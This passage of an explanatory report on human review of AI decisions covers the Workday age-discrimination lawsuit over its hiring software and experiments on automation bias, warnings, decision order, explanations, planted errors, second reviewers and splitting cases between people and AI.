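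The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had seldom looked for any, and the law's design prevents outsiders from gathering it. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to pursue all the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

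### Derek Mobley's rejections

Applicants who suspect that software rejected them can also sue. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He says employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), citing Reuters, reports his claim that several rejections came within hours. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* describes one that arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which led him to conclude that no person had read his application.

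The timing of a rejection email may suggest that AI rejected the applicant without human review, but it doesn't prove it. A recruiter may reject someone on Friday and have software send the email later. A fast rejection can also come from a simple rule, such as a licence requirement, with no AI involved. An email sent in office hours also doesn't show that anybody read the application.

Workday denies discriminating. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said the company's customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that its AI uses only job qualifications. Many recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues also felt they had control, even when they hardly checked what their tools had filtered out.

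### What the judge has decided

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. Her ruling means that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. She did not decide whether Workday was one or whether it discriminated, because a judge at this stage asks only whether the alleged facts would break the law if true.

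Mobley's remaining case depends on "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025, Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Lawyers could then notify people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020, and more than 15,000 joined. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard for this first step is low, and that the court examines the evidence more closely if the defendant later asks to break up the group.

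HR Dive reports that in 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. In June, she allowed claims under California law to continue, and in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims. In September, the applicants asked her to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability.

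On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The dispute concerns three features that each customer can choose to turn on: Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new openings. Fetch might fall outside New York's law, because those people have not applied for the new job.

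The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, the main questions stand as follows:

| Question | Applicants | Workday | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Workday take part in hiring decisions? | Yes, as the employers' agent | No, customers decide | Plausible enough to proceed |
| Did its AI assess the people who joined? | Yes | No evidence for the overwhelming majority | Undecided |
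| Does its AI put older applicants at a disadvantage? | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Did people review the rejections? | Mobley believes not | Recruiters and managers decided | No finding |

Workday says that the applicants reported rejection or silence alike from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If so, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, which makes a fast rejection weaker evidence that Workday's AI was involved. But the comparison can't show that the AI had no effect. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so they would report rejections from both groups. If employers with the AI rejected 99% of older applicants and the others rejected 95%, the applicants' accounts of the two groups would look almost the same.

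Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contained no ages. New York's bias audits don't cover age either.

### Finding out whether anyone reviewed the applications

The amount of human review affects whether thousands of people can sue together. In May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin said common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. Workday replies that recruiters made the decisions, so a court would have to examine those decisions job by job.

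Suppose an AI recommends 40% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.75. One employer interviews 90% of the applicants the AI recommends and 10% of the rest, so it interviews 42% of younger applicants and 34% of older ones, a ratio of 0.81. Another employer interviews 50% of those recommended and 20% of the rest, which gives 32% and 29%, a ratio of 0.91. Both employers use the same biased AI, but their recruiters pass on different amounts of its bias. Workday's objection is about how recruiters used the AI, while Lin's question is about the AI itself.

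Records from the employers' systems could help answer both. If they show when an application arrived, when the AI scored it, whether a recruiter opened it and who rejected it, a court could compare Workday's account with what happened. Hundreds of rejections in the same minute, with no sign that anyone had opened the files, would suggest that nobody reviewed them individually. Evidence that recruiters spent ten minutes on each file would support Workday's account. Rejection rates for high and low scores would show how closely recruiters followed the AI, though not whether they thought before doing so.

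The public may never see such records. The filings Bot Mutiny examined don't show how many applicants the software rejected or whether it scored any particular person. The parties could settle, and a ruling on the age group could leave the question of review open. If Lin breaks up the group, Workday wants her to dismiss the claims while letting people sue individually, but few rejected applicants could afford to obtain and analyse the records alone.

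### What changes if the vendor is liable

Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for audits, not the vendors that sell them the tools. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually can't see the model's inner workings or its training data. A vendor can see both, and may also notice a pattern across customers that no single customer could detect. If a faulty model wrongly screens out ten people at each of 1,000 employers, no employer has much reason to investigate, but the vendor could face claims from 10,000 people. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so liability would give it a strong reason to test its AI, keep good records and warn customers who follow the AI's scores too closely.

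Employers would also have more reason to ask how a tool works before buying it, since they can still face claims themselves. But some might check less if they expected the vendor to pay for mistakes. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two newer state laws that make it harder for employers to shift the blame. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Under a Connecticut law that applies from October 2027, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim.

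Vendor liability could also encourage rubber-stamping. If Workday can avoid liability by showing that its customers make the decisions, other vendors will have a reason to add a button that a recruiter must click before each rejection. A recruiter who clicked it every two seconds would create a record of human decisions without really reviewing the applications.

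## Experiments that try to make reviewers better

A reviewer can click to confirm a rejection without examining the case. Researchers have tried to improve reviews by warning reviewers, changing when they see the AI's advice, explaining the advice and testing them with deliberate errors. Many of these measures make reviewers check the AI's advice or disagree with it more often. Under the break-even rule, that helps only if reviewers also get better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers.

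### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The researchers compared the combination with whichever of the two was better alone, using a measure called Hedges' $g$. Apart from a small correction, it is

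$$g = \frac{\text{average with AI and people together} - \text{average of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

| Experiments | $g$ |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

Overall, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, but clearly better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64). The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions, which include choosing applicants, borrowers and targets, is statistically significant.

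In one experiment in the review, the result reversed between two tasks. People used an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

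Part of the explanation may simply be that advice usually helps people somewhat. If they were already ahead of the AI, any gain puts the combination ahead of both. If the AI was ahead, people have to close the whole gap before the combination can beat it. In the experiments where the AI was ahead, the combination scored 0.74 above people and 0.54 below the AI, so people closed a little more than half the gap. This is bad news for many deployers, who often buy an AI because they expect it to do better than their staff.

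Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents collect experiments on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35).

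### Warnings and responsibility

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes, in the hope that they will stop relying on its overall score and read the file. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 93 people, mostly psychology students. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's detailed pages.

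One group got basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
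| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened for the first job and made them more confident in their decisions, but it did not significantly improve those decisions. Participants were already choosing more than four of the five applicants correctly on average, so there was little room for improvement, and groups of about 30 are too small to reveal a modest benefit. People who opened more pages tended to choose better, but this may be because conscientious people do both. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warnings as a way to improve decisions, although their results do not show that warnings do so.

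The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. If that is right, a bank should hold loan officers accountable for what they checked as well as for how many of their loans defaulted.

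Reviewers are also more likely to correct an error when doing so is easy. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), participants corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Those with favorable views of AI also corrected fewer. The European Commission's workshops produced a proposal that reviewers should give reasons for overrides, but this could discourage overrides unless approvals require reasons too.

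### Deciding before seeing the advice

A loan officer who sees a poor score first may read the whole file as evidence of a bad borrower. If the officer has to record a decision before seeing the score, the score can't influence that first reading, and any disagreement with it is visible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite three studies to argue that it can also make decisions more accurate.

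The drawback is that people become attached to their first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Pure automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases.

The ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, where people also answered first, show how much this attachment can cost. The AI was right in 77% of cases, but people kept a different, wrong answer in about 14% of all cases. They therefore overturned 14 of every 77 correct answers, or about 18%. The AI was wrong in the other 23% of cases, so people had to correct more than

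$$\frac{14}{23} \approx 61\%$$

of its errors to improve on the AI alone.

People who decide before seeing the advice therefore seem to catch more errors but also reject more good recommendations. The effect of the order itself is less clear. The West Point cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues also resisted most wrong advice after answering first, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice before answering.

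The procedure also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before the AI can help. A recruiter with 1,000 applications could use it on a random sample, which would at least show how often the AI changes the recruiter's mind. The procedure would not have helped in Minab, where a reviewer who read only the target file would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the software.

### Explanations

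Explanations are meant to help reviewers see where the AI went wrong. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In 2026, they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many other ways.

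*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile such results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. A loan officer can look up "missed payment in March" in seconds, but a chart of how much each factor contributed to a score gives the officer little to check. This account fits Lu's finding that a model's reasons helped loan evaluators only when they had rich information.

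Other explanations are meant to alert reviewers to bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 non-expert Americans decided whether to grant parole. The researchers assigned each real criminal history equally to Black and white, male and female candidates. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts, and the advice was right half the time.

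The researchers measured bias as the gap between a participant's accuracy for one group and for the other, regardless of which was higher. The last row of the table gives the average gap that luck alone would produce if every participant had a 60% chance of being right about each person in either group.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
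| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from luck alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But the number of cases doubled from each condition to the next, and luck produces larger gaps in small samples. With four Black and four white candidates, a participant who gets three of one group right and two of the other has a gap of 25 points. The observed gaps are no larger than luck would produce, so they are not evidence that participants were initially biased or that the charts helped. The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand ruled this problem out, but that seems inconsistent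 with the calculation.

Participants were also right more often when they denied parole with the charts, but that figure has a similar weakness, because someone who decides only eight cases may deny parole just once or twice. The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder to use. A fairer test would give every condition the same number of cases and use advice worth following.

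### Feedback and planted errors

Reviewers might learn when to trust the AI if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an experiment with very good conditions for learning this. Its 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the internet. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the right answer after every statement.

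They still did worse than the AI when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues found that people overrated their own information more than they distrusted the AI. When participants called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had also practised with feedback, and they later overruled a perfect AI in about 15% of cases.

Agarwal and colleagues had no group without feedback, so neither result shows that feedback is useless. Their feedback covered one case at a time, and an officer might learn more from a tally, such as "You overrode the AI 50 times this year and were right 20 times." If the decisions are yes-or-no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that officer should override less. But a bank can produce such a tally only for loans it made.

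Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the right answer. They may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more frequent, as with the fake weapons that airports insert into baggage scans. Kupfer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people checked more after encountering system errors. In their own experiment, however, more checking did not lead to better choices.

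Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes than for helping them catch more. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, with 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital that tracked only how often its radiologists agreed with the AI would have missed this drop.

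### Professionals doing their own work

The radiologists' results are surprising because Ziadeh and Knoche's survey suggests that automation bias may partly be a product of artificial experiments. The survey compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unlike their usual work. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

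The comparison between online workers and doctors rests on a handful of studies, which also differed in their tasks and AI systems. Online workers plausibly check less than doctors would, because they usually want to finish quickly. But the mammogram experiment found a large effect among specialists doing a familiar task. The effect was smaller among more experienced readers, though even the most experienced were wrong on more than half of the planted errors.

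Results from online workers may exaggerate the problem, but professional reviewers may have it too, so employers should test their own staff on their own cases.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer may catch errors that the first missed, but may also reject correct recommendations that the first accepted. The effect depends on who can override the AI. For example, the loan officer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 5% of its correct recommendations might be joined by an equally good colleague who decides independently. In this example, 100 of the AI's 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

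| Who can override the AI | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Either of two officers | 64 | 88 | −24 |
| Two officers, only if both agree | 16 | 2 | +14 |

Letting either officer override raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 64%, but nearly doubles the number of good recommendations lost. Requiring both to agree makes overrides far more reliable, but leaves 84 errors uncorrected. The better rule depends on which mistake does more harm. The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric identification, so either can block it. This suits cases where acting on a false match does more harm than missing a true one.

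The calculation assumes the two people make unrelated mistakes. But two officers who read the same file will often miss the same thing, and each may check less because the other is there. Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring process with two official overseers and identified diffuse responsibility as a risk. Daish and colleagues cite research in which groups made more accurate and less biased decisions than individuals, but they warn that the wish to agree can interfere with this. There is little experimental evidence on adding a second reviewer of AI decisions, so the case for it depends largely on this calculation.

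### Letting the machine decide some cases

All these remedies assume that a person looks at every case. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline grades.

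Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases people should get. Let $x$ be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. If the estimates are well calibrated, then 80% of the statements that the AI rates at 0.8 really are true. The AI alone is then right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. Let $V(x)$ be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing the estimate. The machine should decide when

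$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x).$$

At an estimate of 0.81, the AI alone would be right 81% of the time and people about 79%, so the machine should decide. At 0.57, the AI would be right 57% of the time and people about 64%, so a person should. In the experiment, people did better only between 0.33 and 0.69. The researchers used these results to predict how different arrangements would perform:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
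|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything with AI advice | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested every arrangement except full automation, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked best. Adding the AI's advice helped very little when people handled only the cases it was unsure about, because its advice on those cases contained little useful information.

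Other evidence on dividing work is limited but points the same way. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which people and AI had separate parts of a task from the start. The average gain was small and could be due to chance. In 2026, they found that some division of labour went with better results, but they warn that this doesn't prove cause and effect.

The human share may also shrink quickly. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people but was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

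Fact-checking lacks much of what makes decisions about loans and jobs difficult. The participants had no applicant to call, and the AI's confidence was a reliable guide to its accuracy. When Allegheny County's software treated missing records as zeros, it could give a family a low score with no sign that anything was wrong. Reviewers who saw only the uncertain cases would miss this kind of error, so a deployer would still need people to check a random sample of the confident ones. In Europe, a bank would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 before it let software refuse applicants by itself.

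### What a deployer would have to measure

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its results: harm from the AI system becomes less likely and less severe. Numbers of overrides or hours of training don't measure that. They describe three levels of success, each harder to reach than the last. For a bank, each level would call for different evidence:

| What the bank claims | What it would have to measure |
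|---|---|
| Handover: officers can take over when the software fails | How well they decide without it, including after months of relying on it |
| Error detection: officers catch bad recommendations | The share of errors they correct, and how serious the missed ones are |
| Synergy: officers and software do better together than either alone | Errors corrected, correct answers overturned, and the results of each working alone |

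The officer who corrects 40 errors and overturns 45 correct recommendations detects errors but does not achieve synergy, because the final decisions contain five more errors than the AI's recommendations. If the overrides block loans and a default costs five times as much as losing a good customer, that officer still reduces the bank's losses. A bank's figures are therefore meaningful only if it states which harms it is counting and who suffers them.

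If officers miss too many errors, the bank also has to find out why. It could test some possible causes separately, for example by giving officers the same files with the relevant fact highlighted. If they then catch the error, the problem lies more in how the screen presents the file than in the officers.

Gaube and colleagues say that how to evaluate oversight is still an open research question. There is no agreed detection rate that separates effective review from rubber-stamping, so a deployer that claims its review works would have to publish the rate it achieved and explain why that was enough.
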